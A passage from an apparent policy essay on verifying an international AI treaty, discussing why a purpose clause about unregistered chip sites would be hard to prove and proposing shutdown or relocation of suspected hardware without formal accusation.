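A purpose clause would require more intrusive checks than counting chips. Investigators would want access to a rival's plans, emails and staff to decide why it built a hundred small sites, and the accusing government would often rely on intelligence it could not publish. The accused could dismiss the charge as a guess about its motives. If the evidence had to stay secret, even a well-founded charge about sixteen chips in a warehouse might fail in the Security Council, where Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories failed.

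Drafters could lower the stakes by allowing a remedy without an accusation. The MIRI draft already requires owners to switch off AI hardware if inspectors cannot be sufficiently sure that nobody is using it for prohibited work. Scher and colleagues also suggest moving small clusters into larger monitored data centres, where their owners could keep using them remotely. A treaty could apply the same measure to an unregistered site that officials had specific reasons to suspect, without requiring proof of what it was for. This would cause an innocent university some inconvenience but stop an evader from using the site.
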